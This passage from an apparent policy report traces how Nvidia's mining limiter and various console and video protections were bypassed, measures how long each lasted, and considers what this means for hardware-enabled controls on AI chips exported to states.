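Pay-television companies came to assume that pirates would break every card. Anderson describes how they planned their recovery in advance and hid features in cards to activate later. AACS started from the same assumption. In *More AACS Cracking* (February 2007), Schneier wrote that both disc formats "were built expecting these sorts of cracks" and that it remained to be seen how well they would recover.

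HDCP's designers planned for a device's keys to leak, but not for the master matrix to leak. The matrix could not in practice be replaced, because devices already sold depended on it. Sony could not withdraw the PlayStation 3 signing key for the same reason.

Planning for the protection to be broken helped broadcasters much more than disc companies. New cards protected a broadcaster's future programs, which were nearly everything it had to sell, since few people will pay to watch a boxing match the day after it airs. A film on disc can be worth copying for decades, and blocking a player doesn't protect the discs already in shops.

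The replacement key also has to be out of the attacker's reach. The reader who described the test discs asked what would stop someone who had broken into a disc player from extracting the new key too, once the manufacturer sent it to the same player. Broadcasters avoided this problem by mailing customers a new chip along with the new key.

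## Nvidia's mining limiter: a usage restriction on graphics cards

In February 2021 Nvidia introduced a mining limiter on its new graphics card, the GeForce RTX 3060. The card ran any program the owner chose, but slowed down when it detected that the program was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The limiter restricted a type of calculation, whereas pay-TV cards and disc players control what an owner can watch.

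At that time, Ethereum's network paid people to solve puzzles. A miner's computer combined a block of recent transactions with one number after another and hashed each combination until a result was small enough to win. Nobody knew a practical shortcut, so a miner's income depended on the hash rate, the number of hashes a machine could calculate per second. Graphics cards were good at this, and miners were buying them during a chip shortage.

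On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that it would cut the RTX 3060's Ethereum hash rate by about half so that more cards would reach gamers. Miners could buy a separate line of processors called CMP, which had no display outputs. A reader of the hardware site AnandTech suspected another motive, and Nvidia may have had both. Miners sell their used graphics cards when a boom ends, which hurts sales of new ones, but nobody can play games on a used CMP.

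The limiter could deter miners without blocking mining entirely. The RTX 3060 had a list price of $329, and an unrestricted one earned about $5 a day in March 2021, according to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. At that rate, the card paid for itself in about 66 days. If profit fell in proportion to speed, halving the speed would double this to about 132 days, which might be enough to make a miner buy something else.

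### Recognising the work and protecting the limit

Nvidia had to recognise Ethereum mining and keep owners from removing the limit. It said little about how it recognised mining. Wuebbling wrote only that the card's drivers, the software through which a PC's operating system controls the card, detected "specific attributes" of Ethereum's algorithm. Outsiders later found that Nvidia also treated a narrow data link to the computer and the lack of a monitor as signs of mining. Both are common among large miners, who often connect many cards to one computer.

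Nvidia first claimed that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. It then said more carefully that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS (its built-in firmware) prevented owners from removing the limiter. Smith reported that Nvidia relied on signature checks for the BIOS and the drivers, so an owner could not simply edit the limit out.

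The second statement was only about removing the limiter. A miner could also leave the driver alone and write a program that the driver did not recognise.

### A genuine driver without the limit

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. In the second week of March, Nvidia released a test driver, version 470.05, to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. Two German hardware sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that the driver let the card mine Ethereum at full speed. Nvidia confirmed that it "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

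By then people had copies. The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, and the driver had no expiry date. Every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had contained the limit, so this was the first one owners could keep using to avoid it.

This was Nvidia's error, and nobody had to break any hardware security to exploit it. Console makers restrict unfinished software to developer consoles, but Nvidia's test driver ran on retail cards. Signing test drivers with a separate key that retail cards rejected would probably have contained the mistake.

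The mistake left the checks on the data link and the monitor working, and the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* explained that owners could fool the monitor check with a dummy plug, but needed a motherboard with enough full-size slots to run several cards at full speed. That requirement ruled out the usual large mining rigs.

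Nvidia's repair, like many console repairs, protected only new units. On 29 April Nvidia released driver 466.27, and cards shipped from mid-May required that version or a newer one. This excluded the faulty driver, 470.05, which was older despite its higher number. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had blown a fuse or two in the new chips so that they rejected the old BIOS, and that the new BIOS rejected the faulty driver. Nvidia did not confirm this. Cards already sold could still use 470.05.

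On 18 May, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. It had originally sold these models without a limit, so it labelled the restricted ones "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the LHR cards would begin shipping in late May and that the change would not affect cards people already owned.

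### Mining below the threshold

The limiter recognised Ethereum and little else, so an owner could still use the card's full speed to mine other currencies. In March 2021, a picture circulated that seemed to show several RTX 3060s mining at full speed, and people took it as proof of a hack. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's unhackable GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* (2021) reported that its source had misread the picture. The cards were mining Conflux, which used a different algorithm, so the limiter was working as Nvidia had announced.

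Mining programmers then found that they could hide part of the Ethereum work as well. On 15 August 2021, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* reported that a new version of a mining program raised the speed of restricted cards from 50% to 68–70% of the maximum. According to NebuTech's release notes, *NBMiner v39.0*, the program aimed for a chosen share of full speed, and if the owner set it higher, the card was more likely to detect the mining and lock itself to a much lower speed.

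The best setting depends on how often the card locks. If the program runs at a share *f* of full speed, and the card spends a share *q* of the time locked at speed *L*, the average is

(1 − *q*)*f* + *qL*

If a locked card runs at half speed, a miner who aims for 80% of full speed and has the card locked a third of the time averages (2/3 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 0.5) = 0.7. This is no better than running steadily at 70%.

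Nvidia could have made the detector more sensitive, but that might have slowed the cards of customers who weren't mining. Wuebbling mentioned in the announcement that people used these cards for weather simulation, gene sequencing and deep learning, and a false alarm could have halved the speed of their work. Nvidia also had to choose rules in advance for every program anyone might write, while miners had the detector in their own machines and could adjust their programs until it stopped reacting.

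Miners also used the remaining 30% by running T-Rex, a program that mined Ethereum at the reduced rate and a second currency at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. None of this appears to have involved altering the driver, the firmware or the chip. The handshake kept miners from removing the limiter, as Nvidia had said it would, but they avoided triggering it.

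The limiter still reduced miners' earnings when it detected Ethereum mining. For almost nine months after August 2021, no publicly available program restored the full Ethereum speed of most LHR cards. Mining a second currency presumably earned less, since miners would otherwise have chosen it in the first place.

### The theft of February 2022

On 23 February 2022, almost exactly a year after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia learned that intruders had broken into its network. The company confirmed, in a statement reported in The Daily Swig's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers* (2022), that the intruders had taken employees' credentials and proprietary information and begun leaking them.

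A group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility. TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* (2022) reported a theft of around 1 TB of data, including source code for drivers and firmware. The group said it had a complete bypass for the second version of the limiter and was offering it for sale. According to TechSpot, the group threatened to leak the limiter's algorithm unless Nvidia issued a firmware update removing the limit. It then demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source permanently, and threatened to publish the design files for Nvidia's recent chips.

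If Nvidia had met the group's demand for an update, the group would not have had to defeat the signature check or do any other technical work on the limiter, because Nvidia could sign a driver that lifted the restriction. Nvidia did not comply at the time.

Source code can show an attacker exactly what a detector looks for and where the code protecting it has bugs, but it doesn't let him sign an altered driver. The thieves did get two code-signing certificates, which had expired in 2014 and 2018. Windows uses certificates of this kind to decide whether to trust software, and Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* describes how criminals used the stolen ones to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's. The cards themselves probably relied on different keys.

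The theft probably did not contribute to the limiter's defeat. Lapsus$ apparently never published its bypass, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* noted that the group's members, apparently teenagers, seemed to have been arrested. The bypass may not have existed. Only a week before the group made its claim, a supposed unlocker had turned out to be malware.

### The full unlock and the end of the limit

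On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, a mining software company, announced that its program QuickMiner could fully unlock most LHR cards. Tom's Hardware tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti and measured 108 to 110 million hashes per second, up from 77 million. PC Gamer cited another test of the same model that recorded 117 million, up from between 85 and 88 million. Results on other cards varied, and a couple of RTX 3060 owners saw no improvement. Two newer models had a third version of the limiter, which held them to about half speed. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported on 19 May that NiceHash had raised these to 90%.

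NiceHash kept its method secret, presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to respond, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. NiceHash may have found a better way to keep the limiter from recognizing mining, or a flaw in the driver. It may also have used leaked material, since the announcement came ten weeks after the theft, but there is no public evidence of that, and programmers had been working on the problem for months.

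Nvidia's response suggests that NiceHash had not broken the chip's security. Guru3D reported that a new driver, 512.95, restored the limit. A driver update could not normally do that if attackers controlled the hardware beneath it. But miners could keep the previous driver, 512.77. Nvidia could not press them to update the way console makers do, by requiring the update for online play and new games, because a machine that only mines needs neither.

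The full unlock came too late to matter much. Graphics card prices had been falling since the start of the year, and Tom's Hardware estimated that a new RTX 3080 Ti would need nearly a year of mining, at about $3.50 a day, to earn back its price. Ethereum's developers were also preparing to replace mining with another way of confirming transactions, and when they did so on 15 September 2022, the limiter no longer had a purpose.

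Nvidia then dropped the limiter in driver 522.25 without mentioning it in the release notes. On 13 October, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that an owner had found the driver no longer slowed his card. TechPowerUp saw the change as a last attempt to clear unsold stock. Other owners soon reported full speed too, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*.

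| Event | Time from the RTX 3060's release | Ethereum speed on affected cards | Hardware security broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia releases the wrong driver, March 2021 | Under 3 weeks | Full, for some set-ups | No |
| NBMiner avoids recognition, August 2021 | Under 6 months | About 70% | Apparently not |
| Lapsus$ steals Nvidia's data, February 2022 | 12 months | No known change | No |
| NiceHash unlocks most LHR cards, May 2022 | Just over 14 months | Full | Probably not; method secret |
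| Nvidia drops the limit, October 2022 | Almost 20 months | Full | No |

Nvidia claimed at launch that the limiter cut the RTX 3060's mining speed by about 50%, but one early test found a cut of roughly 38%, according to HotHardware's *No, NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 3060 Crypto Mining Hash Rate Limiter*.

### How close is this to a limit on AI chips?

Of the devices covered so far, the limited graphics cards are the most similar to an AI chip with a restriction on its use. Nvidia makes both graphics cards and AI chips, and the limiter restricted what the chip calculated. The owners had paid for the hardware and could work out how many dollars a day the restriction cost them.

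Attackers had exploited flaws in Nvidia's boot ROM on the Switch, but miners had easier options than attacking the chip itself. The limiter's known failures are therefore weak evidence of how hard the chip would have been to attack, and better evidence of how secure the rest of the system was.

AI training would probably be harder to recognise than mining. Ethereum's algorithm was public, and all miners had to perform the same calculation or the network would reject their results. Even so, they disguised it well enough to recover part of the lost speed within months. AI developers write their own training programs and can change the order, size and timing of the calculations. They might lose efficiency, as miners did, but no network forces them to use one algorithm. If a chip required a licence for all heavy computation, there would be no need to distinguish one kind from another, but the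 requirement would burden every legitimate user.

A partial slowdown also only raises the owner's costs. An owner whose chips run at half speed can buy twice as many, and one who restores them to 70% of full speed needs only about 1.4 times as many. That was acceptable for Nvidia, which wanted to make its gaming cards less attractive to miners. A slowdown would be less useful against a government that could afford the extra chips, unless something also limited how many it could buy.

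Other differences make the comparison less discouraging. Nvidia sold a $329 consumer product to anonymous buyers and had no right to inspect mining farms. An inspector with access to the machines might have noticed the withdrawn driver or the mining program. Nvidia also had little reason to spend heavily on the restriction, which protected no one's safety and which it dropped once the mining boom had passed.

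The theft also mattered beyond consumer products. According to TechSpot, the stolen data included information on Hopper and Blackwell, then future generations of Nvidia chips, which the company later sold for AI data centres. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* (2022) treated the breach as a national security matter. If a group of apparent teenagers could take such material from Nvidia's network, a state's intelligence service could probably do so too, and would have no reason to announce it.

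## How long the protections lasted, and why the times differ

Nvidia's mining limiter lasted less than three weeks if the withdrawn driver counts as its defeat, and fourteen months if only the full unlock does. For most of the other devices, the time varies similarly with what counts as defeat. The table below gives the dates, with the months since release in brackets. It includes three consoles still on sale, because listing only broken devices would make protections look weaker than they are. For the video systems and the limiter, the third column gives the first public bypass.

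| Device | Release | First public unsigned code | First unrepairable break | Route of attack | Cost or skill per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | Nov 2001 | May–June 2002 (6½) | Same (6½) | Key read off a connection between chips | Soldered modchip |
| Xbox 360 | Nov 2005 | Dec 2006 (13) | Aug 2011 (69) | Hypervisor bug, then reset glitch | Inexpensive chip and soldering |
| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | Jan 2010 (38) | Dec 2010–Jan 2011 (50) | Memory glitch, then signing key calculated from Sony's signatures | Free software, on older units |
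| Xbox One | Nov 2013 | July 2024 (128) | Mar 2026 (148), 2013 model only | Kernel bug, then two voltage glitches | Cheap parts, expert soldering |
| Switch | Mar 2017 | Dec 2017 (under 10) | Apr 2018 (under 14) | Software bugs, then boot ROM flaw | Computer and USB cable |
| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | Oct 2022 (23) | None public by Nov 2026 (over 72) | Kernel bugs | Free software, on old system versions |
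| Xbox Series X and S | Nov 2020 | July 2024 (44) | None known by Mar 2026 (over 64) | Kernel bug | Free software, now patched |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | Oct 2026 (16) | None public by Nov 2026 (over 17) | Bugs in an app and the system software | $25 app and a computer, now apparently patched |
| Pay-TV cards | Each new card | Typically within months | Same, until the broadcaster replaced the card | Keys read from the chip | Price of a forged card |
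| HDCP | By 2001 | Sept 2010 (109 after the first public warning) | Same | Master key, probably calculated from device keys | A custom chip |
| AACS | 2006 | Dec 2006 (under 12) | Feb 2007, for discs already sold (under 12) | Keys read from player software | Free software |
| Mining limiter | Feb 2021 | Mar 2021 (under 1) | None known | Wrong driver, then disguised mining | Free software |

### How the ranking changes

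Whether the Xbox 360 or the PlayStation 3 lasted longer depends on the measure. The PlayStation 3 went almost three times as long before anyone publicly ran unsigned code on it, but the Xbox 360 went 19 months longer before an unrepairable break. Pirates could play copied games on the Xbox 360 after six months and on the PlayStation 3 after 45.

Fail0verflow's argument that Linux protected the PlayStation 3 changes the order again. If the count starts in September 2009, when Sony launched the Slim without Linux, the console lasted less than five months before it ran unsigned code and about 16 months before the unrepairable break. The Xbox 360 then lasted longer by both measures. Starting the count in April 2010, when Sony removed Linux from the older models, makes less sense because Hotz's glitch came before that date.

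The Xbox One's protection still lasted the longest unless the 2017 browser exploit counts as unsigned code. If it does, the console's first figure drops from 128 months to 40, about the same as the PlayStation 3's.

Press reports rarely specify which milestone a hack has reached. In October 2022, *Modders have jailbroken the PlayStation 5 on year-old firmware* (Di Benedetto, 2022) described an exploit that opened a hidden debug menu and could install copied games but not play them. According to De Meo, in *PlayStation 5 Has Been Jailbroken; Exploit Grants Access to Debug Settings*, it worked on only one version of the system software, and Sony had already fixed the flaw in later versions. Almost four years later, Parreno (2026) wrote in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* that the same console "might finally be getting jailbroken".

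### The PlayStation 5's leaked keys

Someone published what appeared to be the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys on 31 December 2025, according to Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped*. Sony builds these keys into the processor, so it can change them only in future chips.

The keys are probably genuine, but the public evidence is thin. TechSpot reported that a well-known figure in console hacking had posted about them on X, which soon removed the post, and that a second had supported his account. Outlook Respawn took the removals as a sign that the keys were real, but this is weak evidence because a website may remove a post after a complaint without testing the keys in it. The number of articles adds little evidence, because many relied on the same report by the blog The CyberSec Guru. Sony had made no statement when Tom's Hardware published *PlayStation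 5 ROM keys leaked*, which described the keys as "allegedly" leaked.

An older claim makes the leak more plausible. In November 2021 fail0verflow announced, in a post quoted by Sirus Gaming, "We got all (symmetric) ps5 root keys", and said that they could all be obtained from software. If that was true, people outside Sony had such keys four years before the leak. The leaked keys can also be tested directly, because only the right key turns the encrypted bootloader into recognisable code. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Notebookcheck mentions anyone trying this.

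Even genuine keys of this kind would not let anyone approve new software. A symmetric key both encrypts and decrypts, so its holder can read Sony's bootloader and encrypt a replacement. If the console also checks a signature, it will reject any replacement that wasn't signed with Sony's signing key. Some reports confused encryption keys with signature keys. TechSpot wrote that the leaked keys verify the bootloader's signature, but a key that only verifies signatures is normally public. Harper, in *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak*, concluded that the console "has essentially been cracked".

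Later events suggest that the leak is not an unrepairable break in the sense used in the table. The jailbreaks that appeared in autumn 2026 still depended on kernel bugs that Sony could patch, and hackers who could approve their own bootloader would have had little need for those bugs. The leak is permanent, though, and it may help someone find a flaw in the start-up code, as reading the boot ROM did on the Switch.

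### Current consoles in late 2026

In September 2026 a hacker called Jordy reported two PlayStation 5 kernel bugs to HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for companies. According to Parreno, HackerOne told Jordy he would get no money because someone had already reported them, and Jordy said an exploit would soon be public. By the end of the month hackers had released a jailbreak called Relapse. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reported that Relapse could run the latest games.

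Sony issued several updates shortly before the release of *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which required a recent update to run. On 19 October, a developer called Gezine showed the debug menu on the newest firmware at the time but did not publish the method. Engadget's *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* noted that pirates would also need a new exploit for the hypervisor.

The version requirement did not last long. GSMinfo's *GTA VI запустили на зламаній PlayStation 5* ("GTA VI launched on a hacked PlayStation 5") reported that a decrypted copy leaked within about a week of the game's release, and that hobbyists removed the version check within hours. Videos of the game running on much older software appeared on 25 November. Fakti.bg's *GTA VI runs on a hacked PlayStation 5* explained that Sony's updates had added nothing the game needed to run. Both outlets cautioned that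 there were few independent confirmations.

How long the Switch 2's protections lasted depends on what counts as running code. Within a day of the console's launch in June 2025, the researcher David Buchanan made it display his own graphics. He used return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of approved code already in memory, so Notebookcheck pointed out that he had run no native code of his own. In July 2026 Gezine announced an exploit confined to a single app. Gezine avoided the browser because the console's processor attaches a cryptographic tag to stored addresses there. An attacker who overwrites an address cannot produce the matching tag, so the console rejects the address.

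The first public jailbreak to run native code in the Switch 2's system software came in October 2026, from Sammy Hajhamid, who goes by pepsipu. It started from SmileBASIC, an app for writing games. *Researcher Claims To Have Successfully Jailbroken Nintendo Switch 2* reported that he found the flaws with the help of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The jailbreak needed a connected computer and ended whenever the console restarted. It reached the system's file module, but VICE's *Nintendo Switch 2 Jailbreak Surfaces Online and Allows Mario Kart World Mods* noted that it did not control the kernel.

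The kernel exploit of July 2024 is the main public success against the Xbox Series consoles. 3DTested described the consoles as unhacked in March 2026, which is right for the boot ROM and the hypervisor. GSMinfo mentioned a leaked Xbox copy of *Grand Theft Auto VI* but did not say how it leaked. It could have come from a hacked console or from someone with access to the game before release.

### Counting the survivors

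Five of the eight consoles in the table have had an unrepairable break, and their median time to that break is 50 months. The median leaves out the PlayStation 5, which has already lasted longer than that. Statisticians call such cases censored because the observation stopped before the event happened.

The Kaplan–Meier method uses censored cases for as long as they were under observation. At each break, it counts the consoles still unbroken and still under observation just beforehand, *n<sub>i</sub>*. The estimated share that survives past time *t* is the product, over all breaks up to then, of

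1 − 1/*n<sub>i</sub>*

For the eight consoles, this gives:

- After 6½ months (Xbox): 7/8 = 87.5%
- After 14 months (Switch): 87.5% × 6/7 = 75%
- After 50 months (PlayStation 3): 75% × 4/5 = 60%, because the Switch 2 has not been out long enough to count
- After 69 months (Xbox 360): 60% × 2/3 = 40%, because the observation of the Xbox Series stops at 64 months

The estimate falls below half at 69 months, so including the survivors raises the median from about four years to almost six. Including them also makes the median less sensitive to the argument about Linux. Counting the PlayStation 3's time from the Slim lowers the median for the five broken consoles from 50 months to 16, but the Kaplan–Meier median stays at 69.

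With only eight consoles, one different date could move either figure by years. The method also assumes that the unbroken consoles face about the same risks as the others did at the same age, which is doubtful if attackers now have better tools.

### Demand or design?

In his table in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, Steil saw a fairly clear relation between the quality of a device's security and how long it lasted. He thought the PlayStation 3 and the GameCube were exceptions because few hackers had wanted to break them. He also noticed that newer devices were being hacked faster, probably because more people were interested in hacking. His examples included the iPhone, which was hacked in eleven days, and the iPad, which was hacked in one.

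Demand affects how long a protection lasts. Pirates could sell forged pay-TV cards and usually had clones ready within months. The Tegra X2, which few hobbyists cared about, lasted almost ten years before Katze's attack on its boot ROM. The rush of PlayStation 5 hacks just before the year's biggest game also fits this pattern, although the people who found the bugs had other reasons too, including rewards from Sony.

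But strong demand has not always produced a quick break. According to TechInsights' *Nintendo Switches to a Custom NVIDIA Tegra for the Switch 2* (2026), Nintendo sold 17.37 million Switch 2s in the first seven months, and the console's boot ROM has no known public break after 17 months. The PlayStation 5's boot ROM has none after more than six years, though the console is popular enough that people have found and published several kernel exploits.

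One way to separate the two is to divide a device's lifetime *L* into the time before the successful attacker started, *W*, and the time that attacker spent working, *E*:

*L* = *W* + *E*

| Attack | Lifetime until the attack | Attacker's own work | Share spent working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox, boot key | 6½ months | About 3 months | Almost half |
| PlayStation 3, hypervisor | 38 months | 5 weeks | 3% |
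| Xbox 360, hypervisor (2025) | 231 months | 2½ months | 1% |
| Xbox One, boot ROM | 148 months | About 24 months | 16% |
| Tegra X2, boot ROM | 119 months | At most 18 months | At most 15% |

Huang began working on the Xbox within weeks of its release. For each of the other four consoles, at least 84% of the protection's lifetime had passed before the person who broke it started that project. If we rank the consoles by the work it took to break them instead of by how long their protections lasted, the Xbox One still comes first, but the PlayStation 3 and the Xbox 360 look no harder to break than the original Xbox.

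*W* partly reflects low demand, but it also includes other people's failed attempts and the time it took for useful tools to appear. Grimdoomer himself had looked at the Xbox 360's hypervisor fifteen years earlier and found nothing. *E* depends on who did the work as well as on the design. Huang was a student working in his spare time, while Grimdoomer was an experienced security engineer.

Another problem with design as an explanation is that people tend to judge it by the outcome. The Switch's system software impressed the researchers who attacked it, and without the USB flaw the console might now have a reputation like the Xbox One's. A fairer test would use features an outsider could have listed before anyone broke the device. The original Xbox had no signature check on its bootloader, the Switch's boot ROM lacked the usual protections against overwritten memory, and the Xbox One had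 both protections, along with defences against glitching. The order of the three consoles in the table is what we would expect from these features.

### When one break opens every unit

A shared secret or flaw has more effect on how far a break spreads than on when it happens. Suppose that inventing an attack costs *F* and carrying it out on one unit costs *c*. If people use it on *N* units, the average cost is

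*F*/*N* + *c*

If an expert costs $200,000 a year, two years of work make *F* = $400,000. Over a million consoles, that comes to 40 cents each, so *c* is almost the whole cost. A designer who wants to keep ordinary owners out should therefore keep *c* high even after someone has published the attack.

Switch owners needed only a cable and could use the attack on the day it became public. The timing attack on the Xbox 360 took each owner much more work, because every console had its own key and the attack had to be repeated on each one. Bliss, the attack on the Xbox One, falls in between, because every vulnerable console has the same flaw but each needs delicate soldering.

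A shared secret does not always lead to an early break. Nobody published HDCP's master key until nine years after researchers had explained how to calculate it, but its release compromised every version 1 device at once.

Revising the hardware doesn't delay the first break, but it limits how many units the break affects. Fail0verflow's figures for the Wii imply that about 41% had the faulty start-up code, and Nintendo corrected the rest at the factory. It corrected the Switch within months of the leak, and modchips for the corrected consoles appeared about two years later. The last PlayStation 3 models went unbroken for more than thirteen years, partly because hackers could buy an older model instead. But a revision works well only if the new design is sound. Hackers extracted Microsoft's revised boot code for the first Xbox in two weeks.

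Pay-television companies got the most from revisions, because they could post a new card to every customer.

### Microsoft's three consoles

The Xbox, Xbox 360 and Xbox One are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. Microsoft made all three, mainly to sell games, and the designers of each later model knew how hackers had beaten the one before. The time before hackers found a break that Microsoft couldn't repair rose from 6½ months to 69 months and then to 148.

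Each break also needed a method that Microsoft had not yet blocked. The first recorded a key, the second used one glitch, and the third used two glitches in a single start-up. Attackers had better equipment and more published research each time, which should have shortened the later times, so the design seems to have improved, if anything, more than the dates suggest.

The change from the original Xbox to the Xbox 360 is the better evidence. The Xbox 360 sold well, and Microsoft offered hobbyists no official way to run Linux on it. Pirates had less reason to attack the processor once they could modify the disc drive, but skilled people still worked on the console for years, and several found ways to restore an old bug before anyone published the reset glitch.

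The second step is harder to interpret because the design improved while developer mode, PC releases and weaker sales reduced demand for a hack, and the dates don't show how much each effect mattered. Gaasedelen's two years of work are better evidence that the design was harder to beat.

### Private breaks and famous failures

Public dates can only overstate how long a device was secure, because someone may have broken it earlier without publishing the method. Fail0verflow claimed to have the PlayStation 5's symmetric keys eleven months before the kernel exploit became public in October 2022. At least one other person already knew about Jordy's two bugs and had reported them without disclosing them publicly.

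Vendors now pay to keep some breaks out of the record. Galván reports in *As PS5 Jailbreaking Accelerates, Sony Rewards User Who Found Critical Flaw* that Sony paid Jordy $50,000 for a separate flaw in the PlayStation 5's hypervisor and then fixed it. Another developer, Andy Nguyen, was using the flaw to run Linux on the console and asked Jordy not to report it. Jordy reported it anyway because someone else had found it with AI tools a few hours after him and was about to report it. Nguyen then abandoned the project. Without the dispute, few people outside Sony would have known that anyone had broken the hypervisor.

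This account and Hajhamid's use of Codex also suggest that new devices' protections may not last as long as the old ones did. Most of the attackers in the table searched for flaws by hand. If AI tools shorten *E* and let more people try, both parts of a device's lifetime will shrink.

The choice of devices skews the averages in both directions. A payment terminal or industrial controller that nobody managed to break rarely gets a conference talk, so the sample favors devices that failed. But the sample also leaves out the Nintendo DS, the PSP and the Wii, which appear in Steil's table. Hackers broke all three within six months, so adding them would lower the averages. The devices are also not independent, because the same small group of people attacked several of them and used what they had learned on one against the next.

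### What vendors kept after a break

Most owners usually didn't hack their consoles, even when the manufacturer couldn't fix the flaw that made it possible. On the Wii, one of the easiest consoles to hack, Homebrew Channel users amounted to little more than 1% of consoles sold. That figure leaves out people who only played copied games, and there are no comparable counts for the other consoles.

Several obstacles together can keep most consoles from being hacked, because an owner has to get past all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of consoles have the flaw, a quarter of those still run suitable software, and one in ten of the remaining owners goes to the trouble. Only 1% of consoles are then hacked. A vendor can lower each of these shares without fixing the flaw in consoles already sold. New hardware reduces the share of consoles with the flaw, required updates reduce the share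 running suitable software, and soldering, bans and lawsuits discourage owners from trying.

Nintendo used several of these measures on the Switch 2. Its licence terms allow it to disable a modified console permanently. An early exploit needed a modified saved game, which owners could transfer only through Nintendo's online service, and the service required the latest software. Most people who had kept an older version in the hope of a kernel exploit therefore could not use the saved-game exploit, as Gezine pointed out in Notebookcheck's *Switch 2*. After Hajhamid's jailbreak appeared, *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) reported that Nintendo seemed to have taken SmileBASIC off sale, which shut out anyone who had not already bought it. An update had apparently also fixed the flaw by 10 November, less than three weeks after the first reports.

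A games company loses money roughly in proportion to the number of people who stop buying games, so a protection that keeps that number small may be enough. It preserves most of the company's income even if a few thousand enthusiasts have complete control of their consoles.

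## What the record implies for AI chips facing states

A games company can tolerate a few thousand hacked consoles, but a few thousand AI chips are enough for an important project. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips in 56 days, according to *Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) series on security hardware for AI chips. The American government restricts exports of the most powerful chips to China, and some researchers want a way to check whether countries keep future agreements on AI. Both have turned to hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are chip features that would verify or restrict how or where an owner uses the chip.

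### Four kinds of mechanism

Location verification shows roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs its answer with a private key that no other chip has, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip's distance *d* in kilometres is at most

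*d* = 300*t* / 2 = 150*t*

A chip that answers a server in Malaysia within five milliseconds can be no more than 750 km away, because no signal travels faster than light, and that rules out China. The owner can delay the answer, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a regulator can assume the worst about a slow chip. A regulator who wants a more precise estimate has to assume a normal internet speed, which is slower than light. An owner with an unusually direct line could then make a chip seem closer than it is. An owner who copied the chip's private key could defeat the method altogether by having a device in Malaysia answer for a chip in China.

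An operating licence is a signed message that allows one chip to do a stated amount of work. The chip checks the signature with the licensor's public key, much as a console checks a game. The licence names the chip, so it won't work on another. Each licence also has a higher serial number than the last, so none works twice. A meter counts the work, and the chip slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. Intel already sells processors with extra functions that customers unlock in a similar way.

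With usage reporting, a chip signs a record of what it did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says such a record might confirm that a developer trained a model with particular code and data. Some chips can also let an outsider test a model without seeing its contents. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with the AI company Anthropic.

The most ambitious proposal, called flexHEG, adds a physical barrier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the chip and, if the parties agree, limits what it does. If sensors detected someone opening the enclosure, the system would erase the keys or permanently disable the chip. IBM and Private Machines already sell small security modules with enclosures of this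 type, but an AI chip is much harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat.

### What Congress and Nvidia had done by December 2026

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, covers only the location of chips. By November 2026 the Senate had added the act to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

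The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would also require chip makers to report credible information about diverted chips and the department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

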